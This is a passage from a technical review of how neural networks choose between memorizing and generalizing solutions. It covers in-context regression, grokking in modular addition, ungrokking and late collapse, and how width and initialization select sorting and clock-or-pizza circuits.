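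Turnbull and Simon tested the theory by training kernel machines on up to 50,000 sequences, with 16 training tasks in five dimensions and seven examples per sequence. The measured errors closely followed the predicted curves. Error on the training tasks kept falling, and error on new tasks fell in the second phase. The theory predicts that error on new tasks later rises to the level of the memorizing solution. The predicted curves extend to a trillion sequences, far more than the researchers could run, so the experiment did not reach this rise.

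They did observe the rise in a network with a random, frozen first layer and a trainable output layer, which behaves much like a kernel machine. It learned eight tasks in four dimensions, with five examples per sequence. Its error on new tasks fell mostly between 100,000 and a million training sequences and started to rise after about ten million.

Another network of this type was trained on only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. In the one reported run, it generalized almost perfectly and had not memorized the tasks after a billion sequences. A few well-placed tasks can therefore be enough for this kind of network to generalize.

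The second phase only approximately matches ridge regression. With ordinary random inputs, the degree-three term captures a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the generalizing solution, where L is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. For 16 examples in eight dimensions, that is 64%. Transformers trained on many tasks match ridge regression much more closely, so they must learn more than this term. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks able to build features may learn another useful term early.

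### Delaying memorization in transformers

A theory of kernel machines might not apply to transformers, so Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 tasks. All three sets had a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. One set was otherwise an ordinary random sample. The other two paired each task vector with its negative, which removes skewness and all other odd cumulants. The researchers also adjusted the vectors in these two sets, reducing the fourth cumulant to 30% of its original value in one and almost to zero in the other.

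All the networks first approached ridge regression. Those trained on the ordinary set then began to memorize, and those trained on the set with a reduced fourth cumulant began later. Networks trained on the set with almost no fourth cumulant still generalized when the run ended at 300,000 steps. All the sets had the same number of tasks, so task diversity alone does not determine when memorization begins.

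The comparison between the two paired sets is the cleanest, because the ordinary set also had skewness. Even in that comparison, the procedure that adjusted the fourth cumulant also lowered the sixth, so the delay may not come from the fourth alone.

This result is hard to explain if complexity is measured by compressed size. In the paired sets, the memorizing solution only has to store 128 vectors, since the other 128 are their negatives. If anything, this should make the solution simpler and the switch happen earlier, unless memorization offered a smaller improvement in training loss. Turnbull and Simon report that the ideal memorizing solutions for the three sets had nearly the same error on new tasks, and that the difference was too small to explain the delay. A direct test of the formula would compare these solutions' losses on the training tasks.

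The local learning coefficient could still fit the result, because it depends on how a transformer implements a solution, and memorizing tasks without these statistical regularities might require more precise weights. Measuring the coefficient in networks trained on the different sets would test this.

### Does memorization need its own circuit?

The kernel results show that a rise and fall in generalization is not by itself evidence of two circuits, but they don't rule out two circuits in a transformer. Removing the higher cumulants could also delay a separate memorizing circuit if that circuit needs them to start forming, as the induction head needs weak statistical effects in the Markov-chain task.

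In two other tasks, the evidence favors distinct circuits. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits behind the different solutions in the Markov-chain task and moved the boundary between them by slowing one down. In the character-labeling task, the two solutions share a second layer but give opposite answers on swapped labels, so it is hard to see one as an unfinished version of the other.

Regression may be different. Both of its solutions can start from the same sum of yᵢxᵢ. Turnbull and Simon's theory depends on task vectors drawn from a normal distribution, and they expect the idea to apply more widely but have not shown that it does. The two views could therefore both be right, for different tasks.

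In regression, testing networks on new tasks while they are switching can show whether they are mixing the two solutions or adding terms to a single function. A mixture's estimates always lie between those of the two solutions, while a single function that is gaining terms can give estimates outside that range. The table below again uses the training slopes 1 and −1, with one noiseless test example at input 1. The last column uses 1.23s − 0.20s³, the best fit to the training data that combines a straight line with a cubic term.

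| True slope | Ridge regression | Memorizing | Equal mixture | Line plus cubic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training task) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 2 (new task) | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| 3 (new task) | 2.40 | 1.00 | 1.70 | −1.67 |

The last two columns are close together on the training slope, so a measurement limited to training tasks could easily miss the difference. On a slope of 3, the mixture gives 1.70 and the staged solution gives a negative number. A transformer does not have to build its function from exact powers, so it might not overshoot by this much. But estimates that regularly fell outside the range would rule out a simple mixture.

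Estimates inside the range would support the mixture formula but would not prove that two circuits exist, since a single circuit could produce the same estimates. Proving that there are two would require changing the weights. If removing some components from a network that has memorized its tasks restored ridge regression, with its higher training loss and lower error on new tasks, this would reveal a generalizing circuit that memorization had masked. A failed attempt would be harder to interpret, because the two solutions might be one function, or training might have dismantled the earlier circuit, as it did with the first layer in the character-labeling network.

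## Grokking: a slow general solution behind fast memorization

In grokking, transformers memorize first and generalize much later. Accuracy barely changes in between, although the general solution can already be forming. The order differs on the regression task, where transformers approach the general solution first and may memorize later.

Nanda and colleagues showed this for modular addition by working out the algorithm the network learns. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112, a and b, and has to give the remainder of a + b after division by 113. The researchers trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. Their main network was a one-layer transformer of width 128, with 512 neurons in its feedforward layer, and every training step used all the training pairs. It memorized those pairs within about 1,400 steps, but its test accuracy came close to 100% only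 after about 10,000.

### Addition as rotation

The trained network adds the way a clock does, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. It places the numbers around a circle and turns addition into rotation. It does this at several *frequencies*. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding, the matrix that turns each input token into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb.
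2. The attention and feedforward layers multiply these values to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output matrices give each possible answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder.

For example, 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a circle, or 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which correspond to an angle of 102.9°, or two units around the circle. The third step then scores every possible answer, here at two frequencies.

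| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the runner-up, and with two it scores 1.60 higher. The extra frequencies matter more with a modulus of 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. The main network used five *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Networks trained with other random seeds used different sets of three or four. Some designs lead to variants of the method, which the next section describes.

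Ablations support this account. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

### What happens during the plateau

The researchers knew the final solution, so they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They calculated the logits for every pair and used a Fourier transform to split them into waves of different frequencies. To calculate the *restricted loss*, they kept only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. This loss measures how well the network would do with the general solution alone.

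The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key-frequency waves. Memorization spreads over many frequencies, so removing a few hardly affects it. The excluded loss therefore measures how well the network could fit the training pairs by memorization alone.

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
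| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Falls sharply | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During memorization, the network does not use the key frequencies, so the general solution is unformed or barely begun. During circuit formation, the network increasingly relies on this solution for the training pairs, although neither the training loss nor the test loss shows the change. At first the solution is partial, and the network still does badly when restricted to the key frequencies. Later in this phase the solution is masked, so the full network still fails on most test pairs but becomes more accurate when restricted to the key frequencies. During cleanup, the memorized answers disappear and the general solution dominates.

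*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends this work to other mathematical operations and describes the masking as noise from the memorized solution that hampers the general one. The measures change smoothly, so the general solution does not go from partial to masked at an exact step.

The restricted measure can also overestimate the general solution, because even a lookup table that is right on 30% of the pairs correlates weakly with the rotation pattern. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) warn in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that a similar measure they use overestimates the general circuit for this kind of reason. The rise in excluded loss is stronger evidence, since removing such a weak correlation would hardly hurt performance on the training pairs.

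A plateau in test performance doesn't always mean that a general solution is forming. When Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay, the network still memorized the training pairs, but the excluded loss never rose and test performance stayed poor, which suggests that the general solution had not formed.

### Why weight decay favors the general solution

A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by making its logits larger. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits with small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second. They suggest that weight decay preserves in-context learning for the same reason.

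They argue that efficiency depends on dataset size. A memorizing circuit has to store more with each new example, while a general circuit already handles it. As an invented example, suppose that reaching a certain logit takes a sum of squared weights of 300 for the general circuit and 0.3 per training example for the memorizing one. Memorization is then more efficient below 1,000 examples, the *critical dataset size*, and less efficient above it. Stronger weight decay raises the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it should not change the critical dataset size.

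Efficiency alone would not produce a delay, because the more efficient circuit could form first. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation where training adjusts the strengths of two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorizing. Each strength is the product of two numbers, and a table gains strength slowly if one of its numbers starts small, much as the two halves of an induction head slow each other's learning. Test loss fell late, as in grokking, when the general table was slower but more efficient. It fell at once when both tables were equally fast, and never fell when the general table was less efficient.

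### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers. To measure memorization alone, they trained networks on random labels, which leave nothing general to learn. To measure the general solution, they used networks trained on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric part dominated the logits. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same logit, but the general ones did not. Efficiency also varied widely between seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than general ones.

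The theory also predicts that a network will lose the general solution if its dataset shrinks far enough. The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. They call this *ungrokking*. The change was sharp and happened at almost the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. The transition point was also independent of weight decay on most other tasks they tried.

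Because the data changed, the general solution is not transient here in the sense used so far. But the researchers only removed examples, and the general solution still answered every remaining example correctly. The network had no new errors to correct, so the result fits a preference for efficiency better than it fits ordinary forgetting, where new material overwrites old.

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights, each on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six showed clear *semi-grokking*, a late rise to a middling test accuracy, such as 83%. Others stayed at a middling level for millions of steps before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs rose to about 55% after 8 million steps, stayed there for 10 million, and then jumped to 100% as its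 weights suddenly shrank. The researchers suspect it had found a more efficient general circuit that takes longer to learn.

The outcome depends partly on which solution forms first, as with the 94 Markov chains, and not only on efficiency. Networks trained from random weights reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 pairs, while ungrokking networks ended at that level with only 800 to 1,000, so a single critical size can't explain both results. In runs on small subsets, networks that started from random weights also ended with a higher training loss than those that started with the general solution, so they had not found the best available solution.

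### A few neurons take over

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) found a similar replacement in a non-transformer network. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the answer was the product of three of them, always at the same positions, which the network was not told. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples.

After grokking, six or eight neurons were enough to reproduce the full network's predictions, which had previously depended on a far larger group. The weights of these few neurons were no larger than average until shortly before the transition, then grew rapidly while the others shrank. Four neurons could in principle do the task, but none of the five training runs reached that solution.

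In this network, the general solution seems to have stayed weak for most of the plateau, whereas in modular addition it built up over thousands of steps. But Merrill and colleagues tested only whether the small group of neurons matched the full network's predictions, not whether it could solve the task by itself. A weak but correct version could have existed earlier while the other neurons masked it.

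The early solution is not always pure memorization. Long before grokking, a two-layer transformer trained on modular addition answered some test pairs correctly. Its accuracy matched the share of test pairs whose reversed version was in the training set, so the network had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a. On modular division, where order matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

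The two solutions may overlap even more than this. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes grokking in two-layer networks as weight decay removing unneeded frequencies and turning a noisy version of the rotation method into a clean one. On this account, a "masked" circuit is present but obscured by noise, which need not come from a separate circuit.

### How long the delay lasts

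A 2026 theory tries to predict the length of the plateau from the size of the weights. The optimizer AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. If nothing counteracted this, the sum of squared weights V would fall from its value at memorization to its value after grokking in about

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηλ)

steps. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, argue that the delay follows this form up to a constant factor. Their proof assumes that the network has already memorized its data and that its output is then nearly a linear function of its weights. They tested the law on one-layer transformers trained on half of all pairs, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The table gives averages over seven seeds.

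| Modulus | V at memorization | V after grokking | Delay from the formula | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,680 | 2,086 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,320 | 950 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,010 | 585 |

The formula's predicted delays correlated with the measured delays at 0.91 across 49 runs with seven moduli. It orders the delays correctly but understates the differences between them. It also requires the size of the weights after grokking, which isn't known in advance. A version that predicts the delay at the time of memorization was off by 35% on average.

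Truong and colleagues also varied weight decay, with ten seeds at each strength. All the networks grokked at strengths from 0.1 to 1, after an average of 12,700 steps at 0.1 and 2,100 at 1. At a strength of 2, only three of the ten did, and at 5 none did, because the penalty kept the networks from reaching a memorizing solution with large weights. None grokked at 0.01 or below either, but these runs lasted only 15,000 steps, which is too short to show that grokking would never happen. At 0.01, the formula gives a delay of roughly 100,000 steps if the weights have to shrink as much as they did at 0.1.

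The theory explains how quickly large weights can disappear, but not how the general circuit forms. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures that process more directly, without needing to know the algorithm. It takes the vectors just before the output for a set of test inputs, groups them by correct answer, and compares the distance between groups with the spread within each group. In eight transformers trained on modular multiplication, this measure passed a preset threshold an average of 950 steps before test accuracy reached 95%. A drop in the size of the weights passed its own threshold about 450 steps after accuracy reached that level. The sizes of these gaps depend on the chosen thresholds, but the internal change was detectable on test inputs before it showed up in test accuracy.

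### Test accuracy can collapse again

Truong and colleagues call the general solution irreversible once it has formed, but they followed it for only 5,000 more steps. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found that test accuracy can later fall in much longer runs. They trained a three-layer network without attention on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, with no weight decay. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million. It then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. When they repeated the run with a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dropped only slightly and then held steady.

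Prakash and Martin saw a similar decline in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Its test accuracy averaged 97% during the grokking phase and 68% later. They describe these declines as a return to chance, but guessing would give 10% on the digits and less than 1% on the sums. They report the effect of weight decay only for the digit network, so it is unclear whether weight decay would prevent the decline in modular addition.

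Unlike in ungrokking, the data stayed the same, so the general solution was transient. Changes in the digit network's weights may explain why it was lost. As accuracy fell, a few weights became extremely large, and patterns resembling individual digits appeared in the first layer. Prakash and Martin interpret these patterns as memorized examples. Weight decay limits weight growth, which may be why it helped.

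In the modular-addition network, the general solution may still have been partly intact. Prakash and Martin compared checkpoints with test accuracies of 13%, 100% and 60%, and found that the same three frequencies dominated the logits in all of them. The share of embedding energy at these frequencies rose from 28% to 89%, then fell to 12%. But in the last checkpoint, the logits still favored the correct answer when averaged over all pairs. This suggests that the solution was partly masked, although the average includes the training pairs, which the network still answered perfectly. Measuring accuracy with only the key frequencies would help show whether the solution was masked or partly dismantled.

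### Does grokking need unusual settings?

For the most part, the long delay in grokking appears only when researchers arrange for it. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, networks grokked when trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs, generalized immediately with 60% or more, and did not generalize within 40,000 steps with 10% or 20%. The researchers also trained transformers to add five-digit numbers. With new examples at every step, training and test loss fell together, but with only 700 examples the network grokked. Two other tasks gave the same result, including one in which the network learns induction heads.

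The type of regularization matters too. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay in modular addition, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. The digit network grokked without any of these, but Prakash and Martin had multiplied its initial weights by eight. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain grokking without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent is itself biased toward efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay is.

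The objection is weaker against the idea that fast and slow solutions compete. On five-digit addition with unlimited data, the loss still fell in sudden steps as the network learned each digit of the answer, so some solutions formed late even without a fixed training set to memorize. A network that sees only new examples can also memorize in a different way, as it does in the Markov-chain task with few chains.

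Modular addition is unusual because it has an inefficient kind of solution that is learned quickly and an efficient kind that is learned slowly, with almost nothing in between. Varma and colleagues attribute the sharp jump in test accuracy to this gap. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. On such tasks, one circuit could replace another while test accuracy changes smoothly.

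## How width, capacity and initialization select the solution

A network's size and initial weights also affect which solution it learns. Width matters because all the circuits in a transformer read from and write to the same residual stream. A stream of width 64 has only 64 mutually perpendicular directions, so circuits that together need more than 64 must use overlapping ones. The cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d at width d, which is 0.125 at width 64 and 0.0625 at width 256. Two circuits should therefore interfere less in a wider network.

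### Wider networks keep in-context learning longer

Singh and colleagues used width to test whether in-context and in-weights learning compete for space in the residual stream. If they do, competition should weaken in-context learning less in wider networks. In-context learning did peak higher and decline more slowly in wider networks, which fits this prediction, but wider networks might simply be better at in-context learning whether or not the two compete.

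To check this, the researchers trained networks of different widths on sequences that could be solved either only by in-context learning or only by in-weights learning. These sequences had the same form as the in-context and in-weights tests described earlier. Greater width consistently improved in-weights learning but not in-context learning.

Extra width did not help networks trained on the ICL-only data, which suggests that it does not improve the in-context circuit itself. The other control showed that width makes in-weights learning easier, which by itself should make in-context learning fade sooner. In-context learning instead faded later in wider networks, which suggests that the two solutions interfered less.

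The evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the interference from these comparisons, and they used only two seeds per setting. Their 2025 experiments also make the ICL-only control harder to interpret. In the two-layer network, a partly trained second strategy helped in-context learning form, so training on ICL-only data can remove that help as well as the competition. Greater width might have strengthened the help, and this control would not have shown it.

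### Two ways to sort a list

Width had a different effect in the sorting experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues. Their networks read a list of distinct numbers and write it out from smallest to largest. At each step, they must find the next larger number in the list. A single attention layer can do this, but the networks have two, with one head each.

In a *single-stage* solution, the first attention layer is the only attention layer that matters. Its head attends most to the next larger number, but also to several numbers just above it. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the feedforward layers then select the right one.

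A *two-stage* solution uses both attention layers. The first layer seems to supply a rough upper limit for the next number, and the second searches between the current number and that limit. Suppose the current number is 40 and the list also contains 52, 57 and 90. If the first layer points to 57, the second only has to choose between 52 and 57.

To test this, the researchers set the current number to 250 and forced the first head to attend to various larger numbers. The second head's preferred number rose with the forced one and usually stayed below it, but leveled off at about 300. With gaps of ordinary size, the second head attended most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

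Longer lists are harder because their numbers are closer together. If a list contains K of the numbers from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbors in sorted order is (N + 1)/(K + 1). For N = 256, the average gap is 15.1 at the training length of 16, about 2 for a list of 128, and exactly 1 for a list of all 256. On long lists, a single-stage network therefore has many close candidates to choose from. On lists of 128, its first head gave more than 4% of its attention to each of 8.7 numbers on average, compared with 3.1 for the first head in two-stage networks.

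The two layers also handle different gap sizes. When the next number was one higher, most two-stage networks found it without their second attention layer, but they needed that layer for larger gaps. The researchers then redirected each head to a wrong number. At a gap of 20, redirecting the second head almost always changed the answer, while redirecting the first head's direct effect on the output almost never did. The first layer thus handles small gaps, which are rare in training lists and common in long ones.

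Single-stage networks with only one head per layer failed on long lists. Networks with two heads per layer sorted longer lists even when their solution was single-stage, and so did one-layer networks with two heads. A second head can therefore make up for an unused second layer, though perhaps by a different method.

### Wider networks sort with one layer

Gatmiry and colleagues varied the width while keeping the numbers to be sorted between 1 and 256. At each width, they classified 70 networks that had learned to sort. All were two-stage at a width of 32 and none were at 80. The two types were equally likely at a width between 60 and 62. Widening the range of numbers had the opposite effect to widening the network: nearly all networks were single-stage when the largest number was 64, and most were two-stage when it was 512.

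Their explanation is that a single head has to tell all N numbers apart. With more dimensions, the numbers' directions can be closer to perpendicular, so the head can order them with smaller weights. Because training starts from small weights, it should reach such a solution more easily. When the range of numbers is large relative to the width, ordering them with one head is harder, and the network uses the second layer.

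The choice of solution also seems to last. The researchers classified the networks after 60,000 training steps and again after 100,000. A few had stopped sorting correctly, but none had switched from one solution to the other.

### Steering the outcome with initial weights

At intermediate widths, the random initial weights determine which of the two solutions a network learns. Gatmiry and colleagues found that they could control the outcome by changing the typical size, or *scale*, of the initial weights in one layer. They trained 100 networks per setting on numbers from 1 to 128.

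| Initial scale of layer 1 | Initial scale of layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

This is probably because larger initial weights in a layer produce larger early gradients, so that layer develops sooner. If the first layer learns to sort on its own, little error remains to train the second, as in the gate model of kinetic competition. In single-stage networks, the second head almost never attends to the number the network then predicts. This is consistent with a solution that never formed, but the solution could also have formed and then disappeared later in training. Only earlier checkpoints could rule that out.

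Changing the scale of both layers together gave less predictable results. About half the networks were two-stage at very small scales and almost none at very large ones, but the share varied irregularly in between. The layers' relative scale is therefore a more reliable control. However, some networks that started with a much larger second layer relied on that layer too heavily and sorted long lists less well.

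The method also partly worked in four-layer networks. With equal initial scales, all 50 networks relied on at least two attention layers, although one is enough for the task. When the researchers halved the initial scale of the upper three layers, 14 of the 50 relied on only the first layer.

### Finding the minimum reverses the pattern

In the minimum-finding task, the single-stage solution does better on longer lists. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the networks on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed.

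Two-stage networks make mistakes when many numbers are close to the minimum, while single-stage networks have more trouble with repeated numbers. Numbers crowd near the minimum much more often as lists grow. The typical gap between neighboring values is about 240 in a list of 16 but about 4 in a list of 1,024.

Repeated numbers are difficult because of how attention divides its weight. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has a score of a₂. The minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if

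a₁ − a₂ > ln n

With 100 copies, the difference has to exceed 4.6. The researchers hypothesize that a second layer may help networks make such sharp distinctions.

In another task, the network repeatedly subtracts the largest available coin from an amount. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to handle larger sets of coins better, but they formed a continuous range instead of two clear groups. How well a solution generalizes therefore depends on which inputs it fails on and how common those inputs are in longer problems.

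### Two effects of width

In the character-labeling task, greater width helped the early solution persist alongside the competing one. In sorting, it made one solution so easy to learn that the other was unnecessary. Both results are possible because width gives solutions more room to coexist and also makes some of them easier to learn.

Singh and colleagues' controls suggest that both effects were present in their networks and that reduced interference mattered more. In wide sorting networks, the second stage probably never started, so reduced interference had nothing to preserve.

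A similar control with one-layer networks would help confirm this for sorting. If they learn to sort much faster once their width passes about 60, learning speed would explain why two-layer networks stop using the second layer at that width. If their learning speed hardly changes there, the explanation would have to involve how the layers interact.

### The clock and the pizza

Width can also affect which of two very similar solutions a network learns. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the rotation method for modular addition from the previous section the clock algorithm, and a variant of it the pizza algorithm.

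The clock and pizza algorithms both place the numbers on a circle. The clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle.

| Pair | Sum modulo 12 | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from center |
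|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 60° and 90° | 75° | 0.97 |
| 12 and 5 | 5 | 0° and 150° | 75° | 0.26 |
| 7 and 10 | 5 | 210° and 300° | 255° | 0.71 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 30° and 210° | None | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 60° and 240° | None | 0 |

The directions 75° and 255° are opposite, so doubling either gives 150°, the angle of 5. A feedforward layer can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. It can build each absolute value from two neurons, one that passes on positive inputs and another that passes on negative inputs with the sign reversed.

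The last two rows show the weakness of the method. The midpoint of two opposite numbers is the center of the circle, which reveals nothing about their sum. The logits for a possible answer c reflect this:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero for nearly opposite numbers. Zhong and colleagues used an odd modulus, 59, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only 0.027 for the pairs that come closest. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When the researchers kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, but with three circles it was above 90%.

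The pizza and clock algorithms can be told apart by checking whether the correct logit depends on the difference between a and b. In a network whose attention was fixed at a constant value, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from each circle, and the clock formula about 75%. A standard one-layer transformer used the clock algorithm.

To study the cases in between, Zhong and colleagues mixed normal attention M with constant attention J:

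M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

At a fixed width of 128, networks changed sharply from pizza to clock as the attention strength α increased from 0 to 1. Across widths from 32 to 512, wider networks needed stronger attention to use the clock algorithm. The researchers attribute this to width making the feedforward layers more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks near the boundary may use both algorithms, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

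These results cover only networks that arranged their numbers in circles, about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task. They also don't show whether the algorithm that wins is the one that forms faster.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) questioned how distinct such solutions are. Gatmiry and colleagues describe them as arguing that some apparent differences may be different arrangements of weights and neurons that carry out the same underlying algorithm, with a common geometry. The formulas above give this view some support because they differ in only one factor. Whether to count them as two solutions depends partly on the level of description. With an odd modulus, the ideal versions give the same answer for every pair and differ only in confidence. The two sorting solutions differ more clearly in practice because they fail on different lists.

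### How many tasks a network can memorize

The networks discussed so far had enough capacity for either solution. In the Markov-chain task, Gibson and colleagues also looked for a point where memorization becomes impossible. Above the lower diversity threshold, the induction head forms first and memorization later replaces it. They expected an upper threshold beyond which the network keeps the induction head indefinitely.

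Such a threshold is hard to observe, because a network that has not memorized its chains might still do so with more training. The researchers therefore measured how long the takeover lasted. They started when the induction head formed and stopped when the training loss fell below the best value possible without memorization. This time increased steeply with the number of chains K and fit the formula

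delay ∝ 1 / (7,000 − K)²

plus an offset. Without the offset, the delay at 4,000 chains would be 4 times as long as at 1,000, and at 6,000 chains it would be 36 times as long. At 7,000 the formula becomes infinite, which gives the estimate of the upper threshold.

As a check, Gibson and colleagues estimated the fraction of chains a network would eventually memorize. This fraction declined linearly beyond about 256 chains, and extending the line to zero gave a limit of about 5,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but both are extrapolations. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* describes a delay that grows faster than the number of tasks without requiring a fixed capacity limit. Over a limited range, this growth could be hard to distinguish from growth caused by such a limit.

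To find what sets the limit, Gibson and colleagues studied the memorizing circuit. Its first layer encodes each pair of neighboring states, and its second attention layer averages these codes into a *task vector*, which identifies the chain. The second feedforward layer combines this vector with the current state to predict the next one. When the researchers replaced the task vector with one from a sequence generated by another chain, the network predicted according to that chain.

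They then built a simplified version of this circuit that can't form an induction head. In this version, they could vary the length of the task vector and the depth of the feedforward networks that encode pairs and decode the result. They measured the largest number of chains at which memorizing still gave a lower training loss than the best generalizing predictor.

This limit rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut the limit to about a tenth, but adding a hidden layer to the encoder made little difference. The main difficulty therefore seems to be turning a task vector into the right transition probabilities, and recognizing the chain seems comparatively easy.

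In a full transformer, the task vector has to fit in the residual stream, so greater width should raise the upper threshold and let the network memorize more chains. All else equal, the delay formula would also predict faster memorization at any given K. That prediction seems to conflict with the longer survival of in-context learning in wider character-labeling networks, but the formula describes the effect of adding chains at a fixed width of 64 and doesn't account for changes in interference. Measuring the delay in full transformers of different widths would show which effect is stronger in the Markov-chain task.

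A longer task vector can also let the circuit generalize instead of memorizing, if it is trained on enough chains. A chain with ten states has 100 transition probabilities, so a vector of about 100 numbers can hold estimates of all of them. When Gibson and colleagues trained the simplified circuit on very many chains, it learned to estimate these probabilities from the sequence and worked on new chains. When they trained it on few chains, it memorized them, even with a vector long enough for it to generalize.

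### When greater width does not help

Accuracy does not always rise steadily with width. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, trained transformers to predict patterns on an 8-by-8 grid of black and white cells. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next color based on its current color and the number of black cells among its eight neighbors. Color and neighbor count can combine in 18 ways, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules.

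The networks saw eight successive grids and had to predict the next eight. A prediction counted as correct only if all 512 cells were right. Guo and Liu tested the networks on rules that were not in the training data, so a network had to find an earlier cell in the same situation and copy what happened to it, much as an induction head does. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in three runs for each size.

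| Width | Layers | Individual runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 17.8, 28.6, 31.2 | 25.8 |
| 128 | 4 | 92.6, 76.4, 87.8 | 85.6 |
| 192 | 6 | 49.0, 4.1, 58.9 | 37.3 |
| 256 | 8 | 4.1, 84.7, 69.2 | 52.7 |

Guo and Liu had predicted that accuracy would rise with width, but two of the larger networks stayed at 4.1%, the score of a predictor that ignores the evidence about the current rule. Networks either moved past this level within 18,000 steps or stayed there, even in runs of 200,000 steps. The stuck runs explain only part of the lower accuracy at these widths, since without them the average is 54% at a width of 192 and 77% at 256, both still below the result at 128.

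Some of the larger networks may have needed more training. At width 192, a separate, longer run reached 88.3%, compared with 49.0% for the shorter run from the same seed. At width 256, the network trained from one seed learned the task in the short run but got stuck in the long one, so the seed alone does not determine the outcome.

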